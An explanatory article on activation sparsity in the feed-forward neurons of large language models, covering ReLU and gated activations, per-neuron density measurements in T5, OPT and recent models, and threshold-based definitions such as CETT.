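# Sparse neuron activations in large language models: why most neurons are inactive on most inputs

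## Neurons in a language model and when one counts as active

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most of its parameters are in feed-forward layers, each made up of thousands of small units called neurons. A neuron takes in a list of numbers that represents the text so far and produces a single number, its activation. In many models, the activation is zero or close to zero for most neurons on most pieces of text, and some neurons stay at zero through millions of words. Researchers call this activation sparsity. Engineers would like to use it to skip calculations that have little or no effect on the output. It also matters to people who try to understand a model by collecting the texts on which each neuron activates, because they find few examples for neurons that rarely activate.

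### Tokens, the residual stream and the feed-forward layer

A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a series of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer adds the result of its computation to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. Feed-forward layers, or MLP layers, work on each token separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

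Write $x$ for the residual stream at one token, as the feed-forward layer receives it. The layer computes

$$f(x) = \sum_i a(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

and each term of this sum is one neuron. The vector $k_i$ holds the neuron's input weights. Its dot product with $x$ (multiply entry by entry, then add up) is the pre-activation. The activation function $a$ turns the pre-activation into the neuron's value, and that value multiplies $v_i$, the neuron's output vector. So $k_i$ settles when the neuron activates, and $v_i$ settles what it then adds to the stream. Some models also add constants, called biases, before the activation function and after the sum. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes them in its version of the formula, and gives the usual number of neurons as four times the length $d$ of the residual stream. At that width the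 two feed-forward matrices hold $8d^2$ weights against $4d^2$ for the attention layer, which is how Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, arrive at two-thirds of a model's parameters.

A layer with three neurons and a residual stream of length two is small enough to compute by hand. Let the activation function be ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero: $a(z) = \max(0, z)$. Let $x = (2, -1)$.

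| Neuron | Input weights $k_i$ | Pre-activation $k_i \cdot x$ | Value after ReLU | Output vector $v_i$ | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −3 | 0 | (−1, 2) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0.5, −1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) |

The layer's output is (1, 1), and the stream moves from (2, −1) to (3, 0). Neuron 2 adds nothing, so the output on this token would still be (1, 1) if that neuron's output vector were (1000, 1000). Two neurons out of three are active, so the activation ratio on this token is 2/3 and the activation sparsity is 1/3. On another token, with $x = (-1, 2)$, the same weights give pre-activations of 1, 3 and −2.5, so neuron 2 is active, neuron 3 is not, and the output is (−2, 6).

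Geva and colleagues proposed an interpretation of this sum that later work on neurons often starts from. They treat the layer as a memory in which $k_i$ is a key that matches some pattern in the text and $v_i$ is the value stored under that key, which makes certain next tokens more likely. To test whether keys match patterns, they took a 16-layer ReLU model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and sampled ten neurons from each layer. For each of these 160 neurons, they retrieved the 25 training prefixes (sentence beginnings) with the highest activation and asked graduate students to look for patterns that recurred in at least three. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. For one neuron in the bottom layer, the pattern was prefixes ending in "substitutes"; for one in the top layer, it was sentences about television shows. This is good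 evidence about a neuron's strongest activations but weaker evidence about the rest of its range, which the students did not see.

The evidence for the second half of the proposal was weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each output vector into a ranking of next tokens and checked whether the top token was the one that followed the prefix that activated the neuron most strongly. In the lower ten layers, the two tokens almost never matched. In higher layers, agreement rose to 3.5% of neurons, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority. One neuron also doesn't usually determine what a layer contributes, since in at least about 68% of the cases tested, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it.

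Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, later found neurons that activate when a token is within certain ranges of positions in the text, whatever the text is about. In the smallest model they studied, ten such neurons in the second layer together cover every position. "Key" and "value" remain useful names for $k_i$ and $v_i$, but the hypothesis that keys match textual patterns is false for some neurons.

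### Activation functions, with and without a gate

What "active" means depends on the function $a$. With ReLU, every negative pre-activation becomes exactly zero, so a neuron is active when its value is above zero. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition for T5, a Google model that maps text to text, and Voita and colleagues use it for OPT, a family of open models from Meta.

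Two smoother functions have displaced ReLU in most models since:

$$\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks, 2016) proposed GELU, which weights inputs by their magnitude, whereas ReLU passes or blocks them by their sign. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced SiLU. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) lists $z\,\sigma(1.702z)$, which is SiLU with a steeper S-curve, as an approximation to GELU. A few values show where GELU and SiLU differ from ReLU.

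| Pre-activation $z$ | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

As $z$ decreases from zero, SiLU falls to about −0.28 and GELU to about −0.17, and then both rise back toward zero. Both are exactly zero only at $z = 0$, so calling a neuron that uses either function inactive requires choosing a threshold and stating it.

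Most current models add a further complication. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested feed-forward layers in which every neuron has two sets of input weights, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and its value is a product:

$$h_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad f(x) = \sum_i h_i v_i$$

The SiLU factor is the gate. If $g_i \cdot x = 2$ and $u_i \cdot x = -1.5$, the gate is 1.76 and the neuron's value is −2.64. A gated neuron can therefore add a positive or negative multiple of its output vector to the stream, while a ReLU neuron cannot add a negative one. The version with SiLU is called SwiGLU, and the version with GELU is called GEGLU.

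Shazeer wanted better predictions and did not compare the layers on sparsity. A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so he cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count the same. On held-out text, log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) was 1.677 for the ReLU model, 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GEGLU. A gated version using ReLU, which keeps the exact zeros, reached 1.645. He offered no theory for the gains. Each figure comes from one full training run, so the small gaps among the gated versions are weak evidence that one is better than another. Still, the ReLU gate achieved roughly three-quarters of the improvement while keeping exact zeros, but the field adopted gates without them.

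Later models adopted the activation functions that scored best. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the families that use SwiGLU, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. Google's Gemma models and T5-v1.1, the revised T5, have a GELU gate, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026). GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model still used in much interpretability work, has plain GELU and no gate.

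| Model | Activation function | Gate | Exact zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (original), OPT | ReLU | no | yes |
| GPT-2 | GELU | no | no |
| Llama, Qwen | SiLU | yes | no |
| Gemma, T5-v1.1 | GELU | yes | no |

The simple definition of an active neuron, one with a non-zero output, therefore suits older models. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, observe that methods that rely on exact zeros work poorly on gated models, where an inactive neuron still adds a small amount to the layer's output. Li and colleagues instead changed the model, replacing GELU with ReLU in an image classifier so that they could count non-zero values. The change lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

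### About half of all neurons are active before training

Before training, a model's weights are random, normally drawn from a distribution symmetric about zero, so any set of input weights $k_i$ is exactly as likely as its negative $-k_i$. For a given $x$, the two produce pre-activations of equal size and opposite sign. If no bias shifts the pre-activation, it therefore has a one-half probability of being positive, making the neuron active, whatever the text is.

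If the weights are random and independent, the activation ratio in a layer with many neurons will be very close to 50%. The T5-Base model that Li and colleagues trained has 3,072 neurons per layer, so the standard deviation of the ratio would be $\sqrt{0.25/3072}$, or 0.9 percentage points. They measured a ratio of around 50% at the start of training. By the end, the average over all layers was 2.7%, or about 83 active neurons per layer instead of 1,536.

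ReLU turns negative pre-activations into zeros, so a low activation ratio also requires something in training to make most pre-activations negative. The training objective had no added term that encouraged this.

### Why neurons and not coordinates of the residual stream

The residual stream is also a list of numbers, but researchers mostly do not study what text makes a particular entry large. Elhage and colleagues explain that the architecture gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over another. Layers read the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and write to it by adding. If someone rotates the whole stream, mixing all its coordinates, and adjusts every matrix that touches it to match, the model makes exactly the same predictions, but each coordinate is now a blend of all the old ones.

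Rotating the values in a feed-forward layer before the activation function and rotating them back afterwards can change the result, because the function acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have pre-activations (3, −1), ReLU gives (3, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (2.83, 1.41). Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). The activation function therefore treats the neurons' own axes differently from mixtures of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for its directions.

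Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by ten and dividing its output vector by ten makes the neuron's value ten times as large but leaves the model's function unchanged. The scale of a neuron's values is therefore arbitrary, but rescaling doesn't change whether a value is above zero. This is another advantage of counting a ReLU neuron as active when its value is above zero. With a threshold such as 0.1, the same rescaling could change which neurons count as active.

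In practice, the residual stream's coordinates are less interchangeable than the theory implies. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. A privileged basis also only makes it reasonable to ask what a neuron represents. Elhage and colleagues stress that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

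That difficulty led researchers to train sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a model's activations using a few active units, called features, from a large set. These features belong to the autoencoder, not the model, so a "dead" feature is a fault in the autoencoder and not evidence that any of the model's neurons has stopped working.

### Sparse activations, sparse weights and expert routing

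Szatkowski and colleagues define activation sparsity as a substantial share of zero or near-zero values whose pattern changes with the input, as it did between the two tokens in the three-neuron example.

Weight sparsity means that some of the weights stored in the model are zero, and these zeros are the same for every text. Engineers can create it by "pruning" a network, which means permanently setting some of its weights to zero. Neither kind of sparsity implies the other. Neuron 2 in the example has no zero weights but was still inactive on the first token, and a neuron with only one non-zero input weight could be active on half of all tokens.

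Mixture-of-experts models leave neurons out in another way. Their feed-forward layer consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model does not compute the others. If the router picks 4 of 64 equally sized experts, 94% of the layer's neurons have no value on that token, a share the designers fixed before training. Each neuron in the four chosen experts still has a pre-activation and may be active or inactive. An activation ratio for such a model is hard to interpret without knowing whether the denominator is every neuron in the layer or only those in the chosen experts. If half the neurons in the four experts are active, the ratio is about 3% by the first count and 50% by the second.

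## Activation density and its values in ReLU models

An activation ratio describes one token: it is the share of a layer's neurons that are active there. To learn how often one particular neuron activates, researchers count in the other direction, over tokens, and the result is the neuron's activation density. Both numbers come from the same table. Each neuron has a row, each token has a column, and a cell holds 1 if the neuron is active on the token and 0 if it is not. With $N$ neurons, $T$ tokens and $m_{it}$ for the cell in row $i$ and column $t$, neuron $i$ has density $p_i$ and token $t$ has ratio $r_t$:

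$$p_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_{it}, \qquad r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_{it}$$

Here is such a table for four neurons and five tokens.

| Neuron | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Ratio | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | mean 35% |

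The mean density always equals the mean ratio because both are the number of ones divided by the number of cells, here 7/20, or 35%. But no neuron in the table has a density near 35%. Neuron A accounts for five of the seven ones, the median neuron has a density of 20%, and neuron D is never active.

In a real layer, the mean can hide much larger differences between neurons. Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons and a mean ratio of 3%. Every neuron might be active on 3% of tokens, or 92 neurons might be active on every token and the other 2,980 on none. In both cases, 97% of activations are zero, and an engineer can skip the multiplications that use them. But someone who explains neurons from examples would get about 3,000 exemplars per neuron from 100,000 tokens in the first case, and none for 97% of the neurons in the second.

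### The same neuron has different densities on different texts

A neuron's activation density depends on the dataset, even when its weights are fixed. For example, a neuron that is active on 2% of tokens in computer code and never on prose has a density of 2% in a corpus of only code, 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% in a corpus that is 5% code and 95% prose, and zero in a corpus of novels. In general, a neuron's density in a mixed corpus is the average of its densities in the parts, weighted by each part's share of the tokens.

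Calling a neuron "rare" or "silent" therefore means little without specifying the text it was tested on. Two studies can disagree about the same model's neurons without either being wrong if one used web pages and the other also included source code and court opinions.

### Longer inputs activate more neurons

Researchers also ask whether a neuron is active on an input, and an input can be a token, a paragraph or a batch of documents. The answer depends heavily on which. If every neuron in a layer has density $r$ and tokens are independent of one another, a neuron stays inactive through $T$ tokens with probability $(1-r)^T$. The share of neurons that are active at least once is then

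$$1 - (1 - r)^T$$

At $r = 3\%$, this gives 3% of the layer's neurons active on a single token, 26% active at least once over ten tokens, and 95% over a hundred, which is about the length of a paragraph.

Real models use fewer neurons than this formula predicts. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) measured aggregated sparsity, the share of neurons that remain unused after the first $t$ tokens of a text. In OPT-6.7B, about 50% of neurons were still unused after 150 tokens of Wikipedia text. The paper compared this with random activation at each layer's average rate, which left fewer neurons unused.

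*ReLU Strikes Back* takes the gap as evidence that the model reuses neurons it has already activated. But some of the gap could arise because the random comparison gives all neurons in a layer the same density. Suppose half the neurons in a layer have a density of 5.9% and the other half 0.1%, so the mean is still 3%. After 100 independent tokens, nearly all of the busier half have been active but only about 10% of the quieter half. The total is 55%, compared with 95% if every neuron had a density of 3%. No neuron in this example is more likely to activate because it has activated before. A layer with many silent neurons would show an even larger gap, and OPT has such layers.

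Neurons are still reused within a text. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, report that non-zero activations tend to be highly correlated within an input sequence, and they designed their GPU code to exploit this. One would expect this correlation from neurons that respond to a topic, since texts tend to stay on topic.

A neuron that is inactive on one input may well be active on the next. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave the multilingual model BLOOMZ-7B factual prompts, each in ten languages. They called a neuron non-activated on a prompt if its value on the last token was zero or less in all ten languages. Under 10% of the non-activated neurons stayed that way across every prompt in the task. When they looked at all the tokens of a prompt instead of only the last, fewer than 0.8% stayed inactive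 throughout.

Those percentages do not apply to ReLU models. BLOOMZ uses GELU, so a neuron counted as inactive here can have a small negative value and still add to the residual stream. The result still shows that a neuron's inactivity at the end of one prompt is very weak evidence that it is inactive on a whole dataset, let alone dead.

### T5 is sparse at every depth

Li and colleagues made the measurements that most later work on activation sparsity cites. Their T5-Base model has 12 encoder layers, which read the input, and 12 decoder layers, which write the output. They trained it for 100,000 steps to fill in missing passages in text from C4, a cleaned crawl of web pages. By the end of training, an average of 2.7% of neurons were active. The least active layer was at 1.1%, or about 34 of its 3,072 neurons, and the most active was at 12.0%, or about 369. The paper's abstract gives the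 average as 3.0% without explanation, a difference of about nine neurons per layer.

The first few and last few layers tended to be more active than those in between, but every layer was sparse. The ratios were nearly the same on training text and held-out text, so memorisation did not explain the low activity. Both kinds of text came from C4, however, so the comparison did not show how the ratio changes on other kinds of text. Activations also remained sparse after further training on a question-answering task. BERT, an older Google model that reads text but does not generate it, had ratios below 10% when Li and colleagues trained it with ReLU.

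An average could hide a few neurons that are always active and many that never are, so they computed the density of every neuron in the first encoder layer. They used a different copy of T5-Base, one that Google had already trained and released, and ran it on 800 examples of 512 tokens each, or 409,600 tokens in all.

| Density in the first encoder layer | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Around 50% | a few |
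| Below 10% | about 93.5% |
| Above 1% | 99% |
| Around 0.001% | the least active neuron |
| Exactly 0 | none |

Most neurons have densities between 1% and 10%. A small group has much higher densities, and a few neurons fall below 1%. These low-density neurons matter most to anyone collecting exemplars. A neuron with a density of 0.001% activates about four times in 409,600 tokens, so a researcher who had run 80 examples instead of 800 might easily have recorded it as silent.

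Li and colleagues add that the other layers look qualitatively similar, without giving their figures.

### OPT has its silent neurons in the first half

Voita and colleagues studied OPT models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. These models are decoder-only, meaning they read text from left to right and predict the next token, as most large language models do. The researchers chose varied text totaling over 5 million tokens, drawn from Wikipedia, mathematics problems, Hacker News and Reddit discussions, and computer code. To count silent neurons, they used over 20 million tokens and added European Parliament proceedings, legal texts, abstracts of medical papers and Stack Exchange questions. They needed only one GPU because they loaded the larger models one layer at a time and recorded only neuron values.

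They state that only the first half of the network is sparse, which seems to contradict the T5 result. In that half, many neurons were silent, meaning they never activated on any of the text (more than 70% in some layers of the 66B model), while the second half had practically no silent neurons. In the layers with the most silent neurons, the remaining neurons also activated most rarely.

One model in the family, the 350M model, broke the pattern and had no silent neurons. It applies LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream's vector to a standard size, after the attention and feed-forward computations, while all the other OPT models apply it before them. Voita and colleagues suggest this difference is the likely reason, though they did not train a second 350M model to test it.

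### The two studies measured different things

The T5 figures are activation ratios. The OPT figures are the share of silent neurons, which can be called $s$, and the mean density of the neurons that are not silent, $\bar{p}$. A layer's mean ratio is the product of two factors:

$$\bar{r} = (1 - s)\,\bar{p}$$

If 70% of a layer's neurons never activate and the rest have a mean density of 10%, the layer's ratio of active neurons is 3%. A layer with no dead neurons and a mean density of 3% has the same ratio. The two layers are equally sparse by the T5 study's measure, but they differ by the OPT study's measure, which is the share of dead neurons (70% in the first layer and zero in the second).

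Checking whether this accounts for the disagreement requires both kinds of measurement on a single model, which Wild and Anderson (2024) report in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*. They trained a six-layer decoder-only ReLU model with 32,768 neurons per layer on C4. For each layer, they counted the neurons active on a token, anywhere in a sequence of 512 tokens, and anywhere in a batch of 16 sequences (8,192 tokens). The last column below is the first percentage divided by the third, which gives the mean density of the neurons that were active at least once in the batch.

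| Layer | Active on one token | Active within 512 tokens | Active within 8,192 tokens | Mean density of neurons not silent in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% | 31% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% | 9% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% | 10% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% | 9% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% | 3% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% | 3% |

On a single token, every layer of the network is sparse, as in T5. Over a batch, 87% of the first layer's neurons are silent, meaning inactive on every token, but only 4% of the last layer's are, which resembles OPT. A network can therefore be sparse at every depth and still have its silent neurons mainly in the early layers. The claim that only the first half of OPT is sparse is true of silent neurons, but it is weak evidence of how many neurons in the second half are active on a single token.

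The first and last layers of this model have similar mean activation ratios, 4.1% and 3.0%, but these means hide different patterns of activity. In the first layer, a small group of neurons accounts for nearly all the activity. The neurons active in a single sequence are mostly the ones active in the whole batch, and a tenth of them are active on about 95% of the tokens in a sequence. In the last layer, almost every neuron is active at some point, but rarely. Of the last-layer neurons active anywhere in a sequence, the median neuron is active on 0.6% of the tokens, or about three out of 512.

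The table also shows that the formula, which assumes equal densities and independent tokens, is badly wrong. For the fifth layer, where the density is 2.6%, it predicts that practically every neuron will be active at least once within 512 tokens, but the measured figure is half.

### What the six-layer model leaves unexplained

In OPT, the layers with many silent neurons also have the lowest densities among their remaining neurons. Both factors in the product therefore lower the ratio in OPT's early layers, which are sparser per token than the later ones. In Wild and Anderson's six-layer model, the first layer has by far the most silent neurons, but its remaining neurons have the highest mean density in the network, at 31%, so the two factors largely cancel in this model.

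T5 differs from both models in its share of silent neurons. Li and colleagues found no silent neurons in T5's first encoder layer, while Wild and Anderson found that 87% of the neurons in their model's first layer were silent. Sample size cannot explain the difference. Since 99% of the T5 neurons have densities above 1%, each of these would be active about 82 times or more in a batch of 8,192 tokens, so a batch of that size would have shown nearly all of them to be active.

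Model size does not explain the difference between T5 and OPT either. T5-Base has 220 million parameters, more than the smallest OPT model (125 million) but fewer than the 350M model. The 350M model is the only one that Voita and colleagues single out as having no silent neurons. T5's encoder is a possible but doubtful explanation, because the other T5 layers, including those in the decoder, reportedly look much like the first encoder layer.

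Training details are a more likely explanation. Wild and Anderson retrained their model with several learning rates (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights). Over a batch, the first layer used 13.3% of its neurons at their usual peak rate of 0.003, 37.4% at 0.001, and 19.9% at 0.005. It used the smallest share of any layer at every setting, so the pattern across layers is more stable than the percentages. Together with the 350M OPT model, these results suggest that the share of inactive neurons depends on choices that few people would mention when describing a model. No one has yet trained T5 and OPT under matched conditions, so it is unknown how much of the difference between them each choice explains.

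The six-layer figures come from a batch of 8,192 tokens from C4, far fewer than the 20 million varied tokens that Voita and colleagues used. Some neurons that were inactive in the batch would surely activate on other text. The first-layer figure would probably change little with more web text, because going from one sequence to sixteen raised the share of neurons in use by only about one percentage point. In the fifth layer, the same step raised the share from 51% to 86%, and there is no reason to think that the rise had ended.

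### Wider layers have a lower ratio but more active neurons

Li and colleagues summarise their comparison of model sizes as "the larger, the sparser". They varied the width of a standard T5, meaning the number of neurons per layer, while keeping the rest fixed. In wider models, a smaller percentage of neurons was active on a token, but the number of active neurons was higher. For instance, if doubling a layer from 3,000 to 6,000 neurons reduced the percentage active from 3% to 2%, the number of active neurons would rise from 90 to 120.

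They also varied the number of layers. Many of the middle layers in their 32-layer model had ratios below 1%, but no layer in the shallower models did.

The OPT models show the same trend. The larger ones have more silent neurons, and their other neurons activate less often. However, the larger models are both wider and deeper, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of width and depth.

Wild and Anderson confirmed the effect of width in models with 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 neurons per layer, both on single tokens and over a batch. They could not confirm the effect of depth. Across models with 6, 10 and 14 layers, they found no clear trend in the share of neurons active on a token, and the deeper models tended to use more of their neurons over a batch. Both results can be right, because the range of depths was narrower than in the T5 experiment and the architecture was different, but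 the evidence that deeper models are sparser comes from one series of T5 models.

One explanation for the effect of width is that a layer needs a certain number of neurons and benefits less and less from any beyond that. Wild and Anderson suggest this, but their experiment counts against the simplest version of it. They trained the six-layer model, counted the neurons each layer used over a batch, and trained a new model with exactly that many neurons in each layer. If the unused neurons had merely been surplus, the new model should have used nearly all of its neurons.

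| Layer | Neurons available at first | Used | Neurons available in the new model | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,768 | 7,455 (22.7%) | 7,455 | 1,364 (18.2%) |
| 3 | 32,768 | 22,743 (69.4%) | 22,743 | 16,079 (70.6%) |
| 6 | 32,768 | 32,200 (98.2%) | 32,200 | 31,730 (98.5%) |

The new model had fewer neurons but used about the same share of them, and its predictions were substantially worse. Each layer seems to end up using a typical fraction of its neurons, however many it starts with. The reason is unclear. Wild and Anderson guess that only some of the random starting weights are useful for the kind of pattern a given layer learns, but they did not test this.

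A wider model has more neurons to explain and, on average, fewer examples of each. Average activation density falls as layers widen, and the number of examples that a fixed body of text provides for a neuron is proportional to its density.

### ReLU measurements from 2025 and 2026

Most current models have gated layers without exact zeros, so the percentages of inactive neurons in the older T5 and OPT models don't apply to a current Llama or Qwen.

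Several recent models still use a form of ReLU called squared ReLU, $a(z) = \max(0, z)^2$. It is zero exactly where ReLU is zero, so the same definition of an active neuron applies, and researchers can check whether the T5 result holds under modern training recipes.

In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured Nemotron-H-8B, an 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that combines attention with another kind of sequence layer, Mamba. On average, 92.73% of its feed-forward activations were zero, leaving about 7.3% active. They also trained Modded-NanoGPT, a small model with 162 million parameters, and measured each layer every 300 steps. About half its activations were zero at the start, as symmetry predicts, and the share rose rapidly to 82%.

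*Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (2025) reports that between 84% and 98% of activations were zero in a 7-billion-parameter squared-ReLU model trained on a trillion tokens. It also finds that replacing SwiGLU with squared ReLU did not affect accuracy, but it does not explain the zeros. In *Stochastic activations* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with plain ReLU had a similar share of zeros, 94.8%, while the same model with SiLU had almost none.

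| Model | Parameters | Activation function | Activation ratio | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220M | ReLU | 2.7% | Li and colleagues |
| Six-layer decoder | not stated | ReLU | 2.6–7.1%, by layer | Wild and Anderson |
| Test model | 1.5B | ReLU | 5.2% | *Stochastic activations* |
| Test model | 7B | squared ReLU | 2–16% | *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* |
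| Modded-NanoGPT | 162M | squared ReLU | 18% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 8B | squared ReLU | 7.3% | Zhu and colleagues |

None of these models had a training objective that rewarded zeros, so a low ratio is a general result for ReLU models and not specific to T5. Larger models are sparser within a series trained in the same way, but size is a poor predictor of the ratio across different architectures, data and activation functions. T5-Base has the lowest average in the table and is among the smallest models, while Nemotron, with about 36 times as many parameters, is nearly three times as active.

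The new figures are mostly ratios, because the papers are about saving memory and computation, and they show little about the densities of individual neurons. Zhu and colleagues found that Nemotron's average sparsity hardly varied between batches. The lowest of 256 was 91.76%, less than one percentage point below the mean. This consistency helps engineers who must reserve memory in advance, but it could occur in a layer whose neurons had similar densities or in one where most neurons were silent. *Stochastic activations* hints at the second possibility, reporting that a large fraction of the neurons in the ReLU model had input weights less than a thousandth of the average size. Such neurons hardly respond to any input, and they account for an unknown part of the 94.8%.

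Training specifically for sparsity can make the share of active neurons much lower. Cetin and colleagues built gated layers with ReLU in the gate and added a penalty to the training objective, proportional to the average absolute value of the neurons' activations. An activation then improves the objective only if it helps the model's predictions by more than the penalty it adds. With a mild penalty, over 99% of activations were zero and scores on benchmark tasks were almost unaffected. This result shows how few active neurons a model can manage with, so it shouldn't be compared directly with ratios that arise without such a penalty.

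Their measurements also show that the share of active neurons varies from token to token. The largest number active on any one token was often orders of magnitude greater than the average, so a storage format sized for the average would have overflowed. Activity can vary as much between tokens as between neurons, and a mean ratio doesn't show either kind of variation.

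## Measuring density when no activation is exactly zero

The ratios and densities of ReLU models come from counting activations that are exactly zero. Llama, Qwen and Gemma have almost none, so the density of one of their neurons depends on how close to zero an activation must be to count as inactive.

A negative gate input doesn't reliably mean that a gated neuron is inactive, because SiLU only approximates ReLU. The approximation is close for strongly negative inputs, since SiLU(−5) is only about −0.03. But SiLU(−1) is about −0.27, and the neuron multiplies that number by a second linear term, which can be large. With a gate input of −1 and a linear term of 3, the neuron's value is about −0.81. A positive gate input can also produce little output. For example, a gate input of 0.5 and a linear term of 0.1 give a value of about 0.03.

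### Definitions of an active neuron

Much of the work on language-specific neurons still uses the sign of the gate to decide whether a neuron is active. Other researchers choose a fixed threshold, such as 0.1, and count a neuron as active when the absolute value of its activation is larger. Here are both rules applied to four neurons on one token.

| Neuron | Gate input | Linear term | Value | By sign of gate | By absolute value above 0.1 |
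|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 2.64 | active | active |
| B | −1 | 3 | −0.81 | inactive | active |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.03 | active | inactive |
| D | −5 | 2 | −0.07 | inactive | inactive |

Both rules give an activation ratio of 50%, but they classify B and C differently. If every token produced these values, neuron B would have a density of zero by the first rule and 100% by the second. Getting the same average for a layer therefore doesn't show that two rules give the same densities for its individual neurons.

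The sign of the gate does have a technical advantage over the sign of the neuron's value. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that reversing the signs of both a gated neuron's linear input weights $u_i$ and its output vector $v_i$ doesn't change what the neuron does, because the value also changes sign and its product with the output vector stays the same. Whether the value is positive therefore depends on which of these two equivalent sets of weights training happened to produce, while the sign of the gate is the same in both.

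As with ReLU, rescaling a neuron's weights can change whether it counts as active under a fixed threshold. If $u_i$ were ten times as large and $v_i$ a tenth as large, neuron D's value would be −0.67 instead of −0.07.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, avoid this by measuring the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream, $h_i v_i$, whose length doesn't depend on how the weights divide the scale between them. They then derive the threshold from the error it causes. For a threshold $\epsilon$, let $D$ be the set of neurons whose contributions are shorter than $\epsilon$. Their measure, cumulative errors of tail truncation or CETT, is the length of everything these neurons add together, relative to the length of the layer's whole output:

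$$\text{CETT}(x) = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_{i \in D} h_i v_i \right\rVert}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}, \qquad D = \{\, i : \lVert h_i v_i \rVert < \epsilon \,\}$$

Suppose four neurons contribute (4, 0), (0, 3), (0.5, 0) and (−0.3, 0.4). The layer's output is their sum, (4.2, 3.4), which has length 5.40. The last two contributions each have length 0.5, but they partly cancel, so their sum has length 0.45. Dropping both gives a CETT of 0.45/5.40, or about 0.08. Dropping the second neuron as well would raise it to 0.63. A researcher who sets a ceiling of 0.2 would therefore count the last two neurons as inactive. Zhang and colleagues search automatically for the largest threshold $\epsilon$ that keeps the average CETT below the ceiling.

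In Llama 2 7B, most contributions were short and a few were very long. Dropping about 70% of neurons on each token produced a CETT of 0.2 and lowered average performance on a set of standard benchmarks by about 1%. Dropping 95% lowered it by more than 5%. *Dynamic Activation Pitfalls in LLaMA Models* (2024) uses the same CETT limit of 0.2 and reports little effect on performance at or below it. The layer's output is added to a stream that already contains the outputs of earlier layers, which probably dilutes the error of one fifth.

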